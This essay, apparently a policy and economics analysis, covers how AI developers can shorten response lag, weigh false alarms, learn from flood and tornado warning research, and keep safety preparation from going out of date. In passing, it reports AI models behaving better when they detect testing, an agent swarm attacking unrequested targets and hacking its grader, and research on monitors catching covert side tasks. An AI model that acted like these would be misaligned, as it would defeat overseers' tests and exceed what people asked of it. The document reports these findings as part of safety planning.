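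Skeptics can also dismiss any warning by pointing to earlier predictions that failed. As Cotra describes their view, people have predicted that one technology after another would revolutionize growth, yet growth in the leading economies has stayed at about 2% a year. Even a good argument that this time is different may not persuade them, because they can easily imagine someone making the same argument about television.

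Institutions also add delays. In the same interview, Cotra said that grants at a large funder pass through several layers of approval, and that people would be afraid of spending billions of dollars on a false alarm. Companies also find it hard to change direction suddenly. An organization can move much faster once it accepts that there is an emergency. In 2022, Cotra made roughly 50 emergency grants in about six weeks. But after a grant is approved, the recipient still has to hire people and get them working, and a decision about billions of dollars would attract far more scrutiny than 50 grants of ordinary size.

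Writing a new policy during the window can take up much of it. In a roadmap published on October 19, 2026, Anthropic planned to have a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). That is 88 days, nearly half of a six-month window, and Anthropic will still have to put the framework into practice afterward. When the company announced in November that it had met its threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications."

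Some decisions depend on what other developers are doing. Anthropic has promised to delay development, if necessary, when it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions are met. Even if it recognized its own progress immediately, it could spend weeks assessing its competitors' progress.

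Mobilization is easiest when money can buy what people need, but buying in a hurry is expensive. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which it attributed mainly to $5 billion of computing power under short-term commitments, along with $2 billion in charges for a donation program. Rijo quotes the company as saying that this computing power cost significantly more than it would have under multi-year contracts. A safety organization would buy in the same market, probably with less money and when every AI company wanted more chips.

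### Ways to shorten the lag

Whether reporting duties speed up recognition depends on what triggers a report. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, and each report may describe conditions up to 30 days before publication. A change just after one report's cutoff could therefore go unreported for about seven months. Anthropic has also promised a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. Because this deadline runs from the company's own determination, it limits how long Anthropic can keep the finding to itself but doesn't help it notice the risk sooner.

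Permanent access for outsiders would probably help more. METR had access to Anthropic's data and staff from August 12 to October 29, according to Brinsa, and published a week later. Evaluators already inside the company would not need those eleven weeks to get to know the data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* contains a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. The company also proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Unlike benchmark scores, which measure models that earlier research produced, these figures describe research in progress.

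A measurement taken earlier in a model's training could also save time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Before the later stage, which teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant, researchers can use this loss to forecast how strong the model will be. The forecast doesn't cover what the model learns in that later stage, so a developer that relied on loss alone could miss an important improvement. Loss may still be good enough as an early warning that leads people to look more closely.

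The natural way to shorten the decision lag is to delegate authority in advance. A board could allow one named officer to move a fifth of the company's computing power to safety for 60 days, and review the decision afterward. The officer might be wrong, but a large company can survive 60 days of misdirected computing. Delegation is much harder to justify for irreversible steps. Anthropic's rules, for example, require board approval for some decisions. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report, but the board and an independent trust must also agree if the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors being just as dangerous.

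Drills can shorten both deciding and mobilizing. An organization's leaders might announce without warning that the window has opened, then time how long it takes until a third of its computers are running safety experiments. They might learn that only one person can reassign the computers, and that this person is on vacation. They would also measure their own lag, which is otherwise a guess, as is the three months used here.

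Two days of such drills every quarter for three years take up 24 working days, or a little over a month of the organization's research. In the simple model, shortening the lag by a month is worth six months of stored work in any window that outlasts the lag, so the drills are worthwhile if they shorten the lag by about six days. But drills are poor practice for recognizing that the window has opened, because everyone taking part has just been told that it has. In the real case, they would have an ambiguous chart and colleagues who disagreed about it.

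Standing contracts and early starts shorten mobilization. A safety organization could pay a cloud company now for the right to a fixed amount of computing power at short notice, though it would pay the fee even if it never used that right. For some work, starting early avoids the lag altogether. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had launched the ambitious research projects planned in its safety roadmap. Security research of this kind is among the measures its policy prescribes at the automated research threshold, and it was under way seven months before the company decided it had met that threshold.

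### The price of false alarms

Anything that makes people respond sooner also makes them respond to more false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the window opens in the next quarter, and an organization can choose between two alarms. The sensitive alarm detects 90% of openings but also goes off in 10% of quarters without one, while the strict alarm detects 60% of openings and goes off in 1% of quarters without one.

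In a thousand possible versions of the quarter, the window opens in 50. The sensitive alarm detects 45 of these openings and gives 95 false alarms, so about two thirds of its warnings are wrong. The strict alarm detects 30 and gives about ten false alarms. If a correct warning cuts the lag from three months to one, the sensitive alarm provides this two-month head start in 15 more cases but gives about 85 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if the benefit of one head start is more than about 5.7 times the harm of one false alarm.

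Whether the head start is worth that much depends on the length of the window. In the simple model, cutting the lag from three months to one raises the value of all the work by 0.25 in a six-month window, 0.14 in a twelve-month window and 0.05 in a three-year window. Suppose the head start is worth ten false alarms in a six-month window, which makes the sensitive alarm clearly better. It is then worth about 5.7 false alarms in a twelve-month window, where the two alarms are about equally good. In a three-year window it is worth only about two, so the organization should use the strict alarm and accept noticing late more often.

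The organization could react to the sensitive alarm by moving a few people and some computing power, then wait for confirmation before doing the rest. If this partial response uses a tenth of the resources of a full one and still saves one month, the head start outweighs ten of these smaller false alarms even in a three-year window, and the sensitive alarm becomes the better choice at all three lengths. Anthropic's policy allows for something similar, since the company notes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that call for less demanding versions of its safeguards.

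The example leaves out how false alarms affect people's trust. With the sensitive alarm, an organization would respond to a false warning about once every two and a half years. If its leaders then insisted on an extra month of confirmation the next time, they would lose half of the head start the alarm was supposed to provide. Telling them at the outset that about two in three warnings will be false would help keep them from taking the first false one as proof that the alarm is useless.

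## What disaster economics shows about warning time and spending beforehand

People who deal with floods and storms have long had to decide how much extra warning is worth, and how much to spend before any warning comes. AI developers face much the same choice between preparing early and acting late, though they might get months of warning rather than minutes or hours. Disaster planners can also learn from thousands of past disasters, whereas nobody has yet seen an AI safety window begin and end.

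### Hours of warning before a flood

*Flood Warning Benefit Evaluation* (Day, 1970) used a simulation, rather than records of actual savings, to estimate how much flood warnings could save urban residents in the Susquehanna River basin in the eastern United States. Day started with US Army Corps of Engineers estimates of the damage each type of house would suffer at each depth of water without a warning. He then subtracted the damage to belongings that residents could move to safety, assuming they could save everything movable with more than 24 hours' warning and only some of it with 12 to 24 hours.

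Without warning, floods would do about $3 million of damage to these homes in an average year. If residents moved their belongings upstairs, a warning of 12 to 24 hours would prevent 22% of that damage, and a longer one 30%. Even more time would save nothing further in the simulation, because residents can't move the building itself. They could prevent about 39% of the damage by sealing their houses with sandbags and plywood and pumping out their basements. But that would cost them $910,000 a year, compared with $173,000 for moving all their belongings, so moving belongings would save them much more money after costs.

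Engineers often use a "Day curve" to relate hours of warning to the share of damage avoided. The curve isn't among the figures in Day's 1970 study, though it roughly fits his numbers. In an assessment of the US Geological Survey's river gauges, engineers read the curve as showing that four hours' warning avoids 10% of the damage and twelve hours' warning avoids 22%. Hallegatte, in *A cost effective solution to reduce disaster losses in developing countries*, a 2012 World Bank working paper, puts the share near 35% once people have more than 36 hours' warning. On average, each of the first four hours therefore prevents about 2.5% of the damage, each of the next eight about 1.5%, and each of the 24 after that only about 0.5%.

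These figures describe what people could save if everyone responded. Actual savings can be far smaller, and one estimate by Tapsell and colleagues, cited by Hallegatte, is only 6%. Authorities issued a warning 20 hours before a 2002 flood in Saxony, but 45% of businesses did not receive it directly from them. The UK government's *Development of economic appraisal methods for flood management and coastal erosion protection* gives a formula that multiplies the potential saving by four fractions, which include the share of people who get the warning early enough to act. If each fraction were 70%, actual savings would be only 24% of the potential.

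*Knowing What to Do Substantially Improves the Effectiveness of Flood Early Warning* (Kreibich, Hudson and Merz, 2021) analyzed 4,468 household losses from six floods in Germany between 2002 and 2013. It compared households that had received a warning with similar ones that had not, matching them on factors such as water depth and earlier experience of floods. An hour or more of warning made no measurable difference to losses by itself, and neither did a warning that contained helpful information.

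Warned households lost less only if they said they had known what to do. They lost about 4 percentage points less of the value of their belongings, or about €3,800 per household. The average loss was 21%. They also seem to have lost less on the building itself, but that difference was statistically significant in only three of the five ways the researchers matched households.

People who had already taken many precautions were 29 percentage points more likely to say they had known what to do. Preparation and warning therefore seem to increase each other's value, as lag-cutting and productivity-raising preparation did in the simple model. This evidence is weakened, though, by the fact that interviewers asked people months after the flood whether they had known what to do, and those who suffered little damage may be more inclined to say yes.

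### Minutes of warning before a tornado

Sutter and Simmons (2006), in *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times and Tornado Casualties*, studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2002 and found that warnings reduced injuries by more than 40% at some lead times. Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful* puts the average reduction at about 32% and the number of tornadoes at more than 18,000. Deaths also fell as lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but with longer lead times, tornadoes killed more people than they did with no warning.

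Kevin Simmons told Live Science that the largest storms are also the easiest to detect, so people almost always get a long warning of them. Only about 300 of the tornadoes killed anyone, so a few terrible storms could account for all of the apparent harm from long warnings. He also suggested that people with more time may try to escape by car, which is more dangerous than staying at home, but he had no data on how the victims died. TraderPlanet quotes a later book in which Simmons and Sutter found no additional reduction in casualties beyond 15 minutes of warning. The benefit of warning time therefore probably levels off, and long warnings appear harmful mostly because the largest storms get them.

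Chatwin, Brooks and Klockow McClain, in *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Death*, ran into the same difficulty with more recent data. From October 2007 to the end of 2023, about 2% of the tornadoes with advance warning killed someone, compared with 0.8% of those without. Tornado strength probably explains the difference, since 93% of the deadly tornadoes with a warning were strong. They found no significant relationship between lead time and deaths, but their comparison didn't hold tornado strength constant, so extra minutes of warning may still save lives.

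It makes sense that the benefit would level off after about 15 minutes, since people need only a few minutes to get to a basement or an inner room and can do little there except wait. Simmons said that in the most violent tornadoes, it probably doesn't matter whether people had two minutes of warning or an hour, unless they have a reinforced safe room. A safe room takes more than an hour to build, but a family that already has one needs only enough time to walk into it.

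### Why the value of warning rises in steps

Warning is useful only for what people can finish before the disaster arrives. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' technical guidance, *ETL 1110-2-540*, tells planners to base their estimates on specific actions that a community has the time and resources to complete. They can then use the Day curve to check whether the total is reasonable.

People have less time for these actions than the full warning time. Carsell, Pingel and Ford (2004), in *Quantifying the Benefit of a Flood Warning System*, explain that a warning system gives people more time to act by reducing the time spent collecting data, identifying the threat, notifying others and deciding what to do. The time these steps take is the response lag discussed earlier, measured here in hours.

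Suppose a workshop beside a river would lose $600,000 in a flood. Its staff can take three actions to reduce the damage (the numbers are made up):

| Action | Time needed | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Drive the vehicles to higher ground | 1 hour | $20,000 |
| Carry the stock upstairs | 4 hours | $40,000 |
| Unbolt the machines and truck them away | 10 hours | $120,000 |

The staff can do only one of these at a time, and a half-finished action prevents no damage. If they have no plan, they spend the first four hours working out what to do and finding a truck. If they have a plan, they start at once and choose whichever actions save the most in the time they have. Buying a hoist beforehand would also cut the time for moving the machines from ten hours to five.

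| Hours of warning | Saved without a plan | Saved with a plan | Saved with a plan and a hoist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 6 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $140,000 |
| 9 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $160,000 |
| 12 | $60,000 | $140,000 | $180,000 |
| 16 | $140,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| 24 | $180,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |

With nine hours of warning, the plan is worth nothing, because with or without it the staff have time to save the vehicles and the stock but not the machines. With twelve hours, it is worth $80,000, because the plan gives them just enough time to move the machines. With 24 hours, it is worth nothing again. The plan's value therefore rises and then falls as the warning gets longer, rather than falling steadily as the common claim implies.

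The value of extra warning also varies. If the staff have a plan but no hoist, they gain nothing when the warning goes from six hours to nine, but they gain $80,000 when it goes from nine to twelve.

The hoist's value also changes differently from that of productivity-raising preparation in the simple model, where extra speed became more valuable in longer windows because researchers always had more useful work to do. The workshop has only three things to do. For staff who already have a plan, the hoist is worth $80,000 with six hours of warning, $100,000 with nine and $40,000 with twelve, but nothing with sixteen, because they can then finish everything without it. Whether faster work is worth more in a longer window therefore depends on whether people would run out of useful things to do.

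The Day curve looks smooth because it combines many houses and many small actions. A family with an extra half hour can carry up another armchair, and the steps in savings come at different times for thousands of families. Uncertainty about the length of the warning has a similar smoothing effect. If the workshop's owner thinks any length up to 24 hours is equally likely, the plan is worth $30,000 on average. The owner can sensibly use that average to decide whether to write the plan, but in any particular flood the plan might be worth nothing or $80,000.

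An AI company might have a similar list, with longer times. It might need an hour to cut off a suspicious model's internet access, three weeks to move a third of its computing power to safety research, and five months to retrain a model with a different method. Few companies are at the frontier and each has few such large actions, so the steps would not average out as they do across a river basin.

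### Better warnings for poorer countries

Hallegatte estimated what developing countries would gain if their weather services and warnings were as good as Europe's. He had no direct measurements for most of these countries, so he started with estimates of the benefits in Europe. He assumed that low-income countries already received 10% of the equivalent benefits, lower-middle-income countries 20% and upper-middle-income countries half. Closing the gap would cost about $1 billion a year and bring benefits of $4 billion to $36 billion.

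Most of those benefits, between $3 billion and $30 billion, would come from everyday uses of better forecasts, such as in farming and energy. Disaster warnings would prevent $300 million to $2 billion in property damage and save an average of 23,000 lives a year, which Hallegatte valued at $700 million to $3.5 billion. Counting only disasters, each dollar spent would return between $1 and $5.50.

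That range depends heavily on the low value he put on a life, which followed the guidelines of the project he was writing for. At the €1 million per life he also cites from French transport planning, the lives saved would alone be worth €23 billion a year. A benefit-cost ratio can therefore change severalfold even when the warnings have the same effect.

The upgrade is cheap because others have already paid for the most expensive parts, such as satellites and global forecasts. Many countries lack the ability to interpret a forecast, turn it into a local warning and get it to people who can act on it. An AI company that already measures its models closely might be in a similar position, and could gain a lot from something as simple as a rule about who must act on the measurements.

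Equipment that exists before the warning can also make the warning far more valuable. When forecasters predicted floods in the Gard region of France in 2002, the authorities moved 22 of the country's 26 suitable rescue helicopters into the area beforehand. Local emergency services credited this with saving about a hundred lives. The helicopters could be moved in a few hours, which would not have been enough time to buy any.

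### Spending before any warning

Some protection works without a warning. A house built to withstand an earthquake is just as strong if the earthquake comes as a surprise. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) analyzes such measures in the United States. According to the institute's summary, *Mitigation Saves* (2020), adopting up-to-date building codes saves $11 for every dollar spent, and federal grants for reducing disaster risk save $6. Building to a higher standard than the codes require saves $4, as does strengthening existing buildings or infrastructure such as roads and power lines.

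These are national averages, and the ratio for strengthening existing buildings ranges from 2 to 13 depending on the hazard. The ratios also count savings over a long period. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI) reports that the 2018 edition assumed that buildings last 75 years, up from 50 in earlier work. The funders of earlier editions included the International Code Council, which writes model building codes and has an interest in a high ratio for adopting them.

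In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared US election results with government spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster, but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 in future damage, and therefore concluded that electoral incentives lead the government to spend too little on it.

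The likely reason is that relief is easier to see than prevention. A family that gets a check after a flood knows who sent it, while a family whose house stayed dry may never learn that an official paid for better drainage six years earlier. An official who learns that voters respond this way may see spending on drainage as bad for their career.

Not everyone agrees that voters are so shortsighted. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor concluded in 2022 that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness, according to a summary in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Both findings could be right, since people can sincerely want their government to prepare and still not think about it when they vote.

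The $15 estimate of the return on preparedness may not apply at every level of spending. If governments have neglected preparedness for years, many of the best projects are still unfunded, so an extra dollar can achieve a lot. The return should fall as governments complete those projects.

The timing of spending matters especially for vaccine factories. The economists Rachel Glennerster, Christopher Snyder and Brandon Joel Tan have compared the costs and benefits of preparing for pandemics, and argue for investing in vaccine capacity before the next one. A factory built early may stand idle for years, which is expensive. But if construction starts during a pandemic, the factory, like the inspection team described earlier, is no use until it is finished, and governments would be competing with each other for equipment and staff.

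### How far this applies to AI

The benefit-cost ratios are the least useful of these findings for AI, because they depend on disasters that recur. If a stronger building saves $11 over 75 years for every extra dollar it cost, it saves only about 15 cents in an average year, ignoring discounting. The investment pays off because the building will stand through many storms, and engineers have good records of how often storms come. The AI safety window may open only once, and preparation for it may stop being useful within about six years.

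The calculation is different for an event that may happen only once. Suppose a measure costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million in harm if the window opened while the measure still worked. It is worth buying if the chance of that happening is more than 2%. We have no record of earlier windows from which to estimate whether the chance is 1% or 40%, and applying an 11-to-1 ratio from building codes would only hide the fact that we are guessing at it.

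An average over completed or carefully chosen projects is also weak evidence of how the next one will do. In Day's simulation, residents across the whole basin saved about $5.30 for every dollar they spent moving belongings. But in Carbondale, Pennsylvania, they would have spent about $3,000 a year and saved nothing. Floods there mostly seeped into basements, and many residents had already moved their belongings out permanently, so a warning could do little to reduce their losses. A funder choosing among AI safety projects has to know whether each one is like Carbondale, and can't learn that from an average.

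People may also dispute the warning itself, because experts can look at the same AI measurements and disagree about whether anything dangerous is happening, whereas flood forecasters can point to a gauge upstream. The closest parallel in the disaster literature is the harm done by false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* reports that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people in areas where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. False alarms and lead times had effects of about the same size, so warning more readily to gain a few minutes may not reduce deaths.

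Hallegatte gives the example of New Orleans, where unnecessary evacuations for hurricanes in 1998 and 2004 made it harder to persuade residents to leave before Hurricane Katrina. False alarms about AI could easily do the same kind of damage, and they might do more, because an AI warning can remain in dispute for years, while a failed flood forecast is clearly wrong by the following week.

One remedy is to start with the partial response described earlier and follow it with a fuller one after confirmation. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* examines this approach. Flood forecasts become more reliable as the event gets closer. With AI, the first step would have to be cheap enough for skeptics to tolerate.

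Another difference is that each item saved from a flood has value on its own. A family that saves its television benefits even if it loses its sofa. Some AI safety work is similar, since fixing one security hole may help even if others remain. But a fifth of the work needed to make a powerful system safe could be worth almost nothing, as in the threshold case earlier. The steep start of the Day curve, where the first few hours of warning do the most good, therefore applies to AI only where partly completed work gives some protection.

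The leveling off may not carry over well either, because it happens when people have done everything they know how to do. In a long safety window, researchers would keep discovering new things worth doing, with AI's help. The benefit should level off for a fixed set of tasks, such as changing passwords or moving computing power, but it need not for research.

The German finding that warnings helped only people who knew what to do is more likely to apply to AI, because it doesn't depend on how often floods occur. It could even understate the problem, because Kreibich and colleagues found that people who had been through a flood before were more likely to know what to do, and nobody will have been through a safety window before. AI might make up for some of this by helping people write a plan after the window opens, which a family has no time to do once their street is flooding. That would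 help most in a window of a year or more. It would help less in a window of a few weeks, because people would still have to read the plan, argue about it and find someone with the authority to carry it out.

The finding that the value of warning rises in steps also applies to AI safety, and organizations can use it to plan. Like the Corps' planners, they can list the actions they would take, estimate how long each one needs, and check which would fit into a window of two, six or twelve months after subtracting the response lag.

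## How quickly safety preparation goes out of date

A company's list of emergency actions, with an estimate of how long each one takes, is useful when finished. A year later, the company may be training its models differently, and its five-month estimate for retraining one could be badly wrong. Under the simple model's assumption, half of all prepared work still applies when the window opens, but the true share depends on how old the work is and what has changed since.

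Preparation is obsolete to the extent that people would have to redo it during the window. If a test bed took twelve months to build and needs nine months of rework before it runs on the new systems, its usable share is 25%. Work that was wrong from the start, such as a safety technique that never worked, is a separate problem because updating can't fix it.

### Why work stops being useful

A new architecture or training method can remove what a safety tool depends on. For example, developers can look for problems in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but they couldn't do this if the next generation reasoned in internal numbers rather than words. Ordinary upgrades cause a milder version of this problem. Interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to break down a model's internal activity into features that people can recognize. Each autoencoder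 learns from a single model, so when the next model arrives, researchers keep their method and most of their code but have to train a new autoencoder and work out again what its features mean.

A new AI capability can defeat a safety tool that still works as its makers intended. AI systems can typically tell when they are being tested, and they behave better when they can, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A behavioral test may therefore stop being informative after years of use, even if nobody has changed it. Safeguards designed for one AI at a time have a similar weakness. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Checking each agent separately might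 not have revealed that risk.

Tests of ability go out of date more simply, because models improve until they all pass. Even a sound test then no longer shows which model is stronger or how close any of them is to a dangerous level.

Plans and agreements can also become obsolete when the people or companies involved change, even if AI makes no progress. An agreement among the three leading companies is worth much less once a fourth has caught up, and an emergency contact list may be out of date after an election.

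### A half-life for preparation

A simple way to put numbers on this is to treat preparation like a radioactive material, which loses half of what remains in each equal period:

usable share = 2^(−age / half-life)

Age is the time between doing the work and the window opening. The table uses three illustrative half-lives because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Age when the window opens | Half-life of 9 months | Half-life of 18 months | Half-life of 60 months |
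|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 63% | 79% | 93% |
| 12 months | 40% | 63% | 87% |
| 24 months | 16% | 40% | 76% |
| 36 months | 6% | 25% | 66% |

If AI progress is what makes work obsolete, doubling the pace of progress halves the work's half-life. An 18-month half-life becomes nine months, and the usable share of three-year-old work falls from 25% to 6%. The pace at Anthropic is now close to double, though Mowshowitz reports that METR's estimate of the speedup there ranges from 1.3 to 3 times. Over that range, an 18-month half-life would shrink to between 14 and six months, and three-year-old work would keep between 16% and less than 2% of its value.

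Those figures assume that the faster pace lasted all three years. If the pace doubled only in the last year, the work has been through four years of progress at the old pace, and 16% of it is still usable. Estimates of the usable share should therefore be based on how far AI has advanced since the work was done, with the work's age in months as a rough substitute.

The smooth curve describes a large collection of work. A single tool is more likely to work well for a while and then fail all at once, so 25% is better read as a one-in-four chance that the tool still works.

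The half-life also limits how much usable research a group can build up. Suppose a group does one month of research every month. If the half-life is 18 months, the group has nearly 16 months of usable research after two years and can never have more than 26, because at that point old work goes out of date as fast as the group does new work. If the half-life is nine months, it has 11 usable months after two years and can never have more than 13. Most of the effort is therefore wasted if the group starts such short-lived work many years ahead. If the half-life is five years, the group has 21 usable months after two years and the limit is about 87, so starting early is worthwhile.

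### Tests that models outgrew

How quickly safety preparation goes out of date is best documented for tests of what AI can do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks used for the first measurements took people eight hours or less. METR had to release a larger set about ten months later, and within weeks it described that set as nearly saturated too.

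A saturated test becomes very imprecise before it becomes useless. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Anyone deciding whether the safety window had opened would have needed to know which end of that range was right. Cotra's forecasts also went out of date quickly. In January 2026, her median guess was that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but seven weeks later she already thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

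Anthropic's cybersecurity tests also went out of date, as its autonomy tests had. In the system card for Opus 4.6, which reports on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated all of the cybersecurity tests, scoring about 100% on one called Cybench. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use these tests to track progress.

Benchmarks can hide important differences between models that score near the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview looked similar because both scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them. However, the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks.

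When models outgrow a safety test, a hurried replacement may be worse than the original. Anthropic used a survey of 16 employees in place of its autonomy tests. METR pointed out that the lowest answer available to the main question was "unlikely," which the survey defined as any chance below 50%. Five of the 16 first gave an answer other than "unlikely," and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR reviewed this evidence from early March to late April, and its conclusions didn't cover Mythos Preview, which was more capable than the model under review.

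Even a good experimental method can become unreliable when people change how they work. METR ran a randomized trial of whether AI speeds up software developers, and found that early-2025 models slowed experienced ones down. METR now calls the method unreliable because of problems in its follow-up study. Some developers refused to take part, or left out tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the results probably understated how much AI helped. Many also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

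Some tests are staying useful for longer. When Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026, they added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Tasks like this leave models plenty of room to improve, but people have to score them by hand.

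Evaluators are also relying more on other evidence. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model's ability on checkable tasks mainly from one test of speeding up the training of a small language model, a questionnaire, and an interview with a researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold, though he thinks most of the decisions are good.

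All this suggests that a difficult test stays useful for roughly a year, and for less time when progress is fast. But tests go out of date especially quickly because their makers aim them at the edge of what AI can do. It would be a mistake to assume that a trained team or a way of securing computers goes out of date at the same rate.

### Ideas that carried over

Some older alignment ideas have lasted much better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce the kinds of outputs that people prefer when they compare several. Paul Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and Anthropic was still using it to train Opus 4.6 nearly nine years later. The method worked for both, even though a backflipping robot is a very poor stand-in for a language model that writes software.

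The description of a good AI assistant as helpful, honest and harmless has also survived. Anthropic credits it to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. The description now has a use that few people in 2021 would have planned. Anthropic tests versions of a model with this training alongside "helpful-only" versions without the harmlessness training, to find out what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

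Old tools can also have new uses. When METR studied whether one AI could catch another secretly working on a side task, it took the second AI's ordinary work from a set of tasks it had already built to measure ability. A task that is too easy to measure a strong model's ability may still be good cover for a side task.

These examples are a biased sample, because people remember the ideas that lasted. Human feedback also had a commercial use, so AI companies paid for years of work to adapt it to each new generation. A safety method that doesn't improve a product might need just as much adaptation but not receive it. A method can also last without being good enough. The agents in the swarm Amodei describes were modern systems, and they still tried to hack the program grading them.

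Methods and work habits seem to go out of date more slowly than particular results. A sparse autoencoder trained on a 2024 model is little use for a 2026 model, but a researcher who trained one in 2024 can train the next one much faster. Someone preparing for a window that may be several years away should therefore put more effort into methods and skills, and leave work that depends on a particular model until later.

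### Whether early experiments are informative at all

Some safety researchers doubt that experiments done before the window reveal much, even when they are new. The AI that worries them, capable enough to cause a catastrophe if its developer is careless, doesn't exist yet. Experiments today have to use weaker models, which may lack the abilities that will make the real system dangerous. On this view, about 90% of the real work will happen between when a company trains its first such model and when it starts using the model internally, and exact results from before then, such as one technique scoring four points higher than another, will hardly matter.

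Amodei makes a related argument about pausing AI development in 2023. Models at that time couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that using the extra time to study their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight," thinks an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk, and now proposes slowing down.

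Amodei has a stake in the question, since a pause in 2023 would have stopped his own company too. His comparison is a good one for research on deception, because nobody can study how a model deceives people if it isn't capable of deceiving them. But a weak proxy can be good enough for other questions. Biologists learned a great deal about human genes by studying bacteria, though they learned nothing about human psychology. A pause could also have given people time to train inspectors or improve computer security, and neither depends much on how capable the models are.

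Researchers who expect 90% of the work to come late may still want to experiment now. They argue that safety researchers' time will be so scarce in the window that saving days of it justifies months of work beforehand. Early experiments show who is good at which kind of research and produce reusable software. They may also suggest which technique to try first, even if the exact scores mean little.

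The last benefit depends heavily on the length of the window. Suppose researchers have ten candidate techniques, only one of which works, and each takes three weeks to try on the real system. A six-month window with a three-month lag leaves 13 weeks, enough to try four techniques one after another. Four chosen at random have a 40% chance of including the one that works. If earlier experiments help the researchers choose four with a 70% chance of including it, those experiments raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points, even though they will sometimes point to the wrong four. A twelve-month window leaves enough time to try all ten, so the earlier experiments would save some weeks but not change the outcome.

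The same example shows how early experiments could do harm. If weak models are so misleading that the list includes the right technique only 20% of the time, choosing the list at random would have worked better. A perfect reasoner would recognize that the evidence was weak and ignore it, but researchers tend to trust their results too much, especially when they are new to the field and mistake an expert's warnings about weak evidence for modesty. A long window gives them time to discover the mistake and try the techniques they rejected, but a short one may not.

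At present, the best argument that a model is safe is often that it isn't capable enough to do serious harm. Early work on that argument is certain to expire, because the argument fails as soon as a model is capable enough. As a sensible precaution, Anthropic promised when it released Claude Opus 4.5 that it would write a sabotage risk report for every stronger frontier model, to the standard required at the next capability threshold, whether or not the model had reached it. Writing these reports early gives its staff practice in an argument they will need later, and exposes gaps while the models are still fairly weak.

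### Maintenance or rebuilding

People can repair outdated preparation after the window opens, if there is time. Suppose a tool needs six weeks of repairs and the response lag is three months. The repairs take up half of the time left after the lag in a six-month window and less than 5% of it in a three-year window. In a four-month window, people can't finish them. Keeping preparation up to date is therefore most valuable when the window is short but still long enough for people to use it.

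The value of maintaining a tool depends on whether other work has to wait while it is repaired. Suppose a group has ten people and AI gives it the simple model's threefold speed-up. If the tool is a monitor that must work before anyone can safely let AIs do research, a six-week delay loses the group four and a half months of research. To make up for that, the group would have to do nine months of extra research beforehand, because only half of it would still be usable. If the tool is a test bed that makes research 10% faster, the same delay loses less than half a month, and about nine person-months of extra research would make up for it. If maintenance takes one person-month per quarter, maintaining the test bed is worthwhile for a little over two years, and maintaining the monitor is worthwhile for as long as anyone is likely to wait.

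Repairs don't delay anything if staff can finish them while their leaders are still deciding what to do. For that to happen, somebody must have noticed that the tool is broken and have permission to fix it.

Rebuilding a tool can take less work than constantly updating it. If a tool took twelve person-months to build, updating it for three years at one person-month per quarter takes as much work as building it again. AI makes rebuilding more attractive because it is good at writing software. If it cut the labor of rebuilding by four fifths, nine months of updates at the old rate would take more work than a new tool. But AI would presumably reduce the work of updating too, and a group that plans to rebuild still has to do it before the window opens or lose time inside it.

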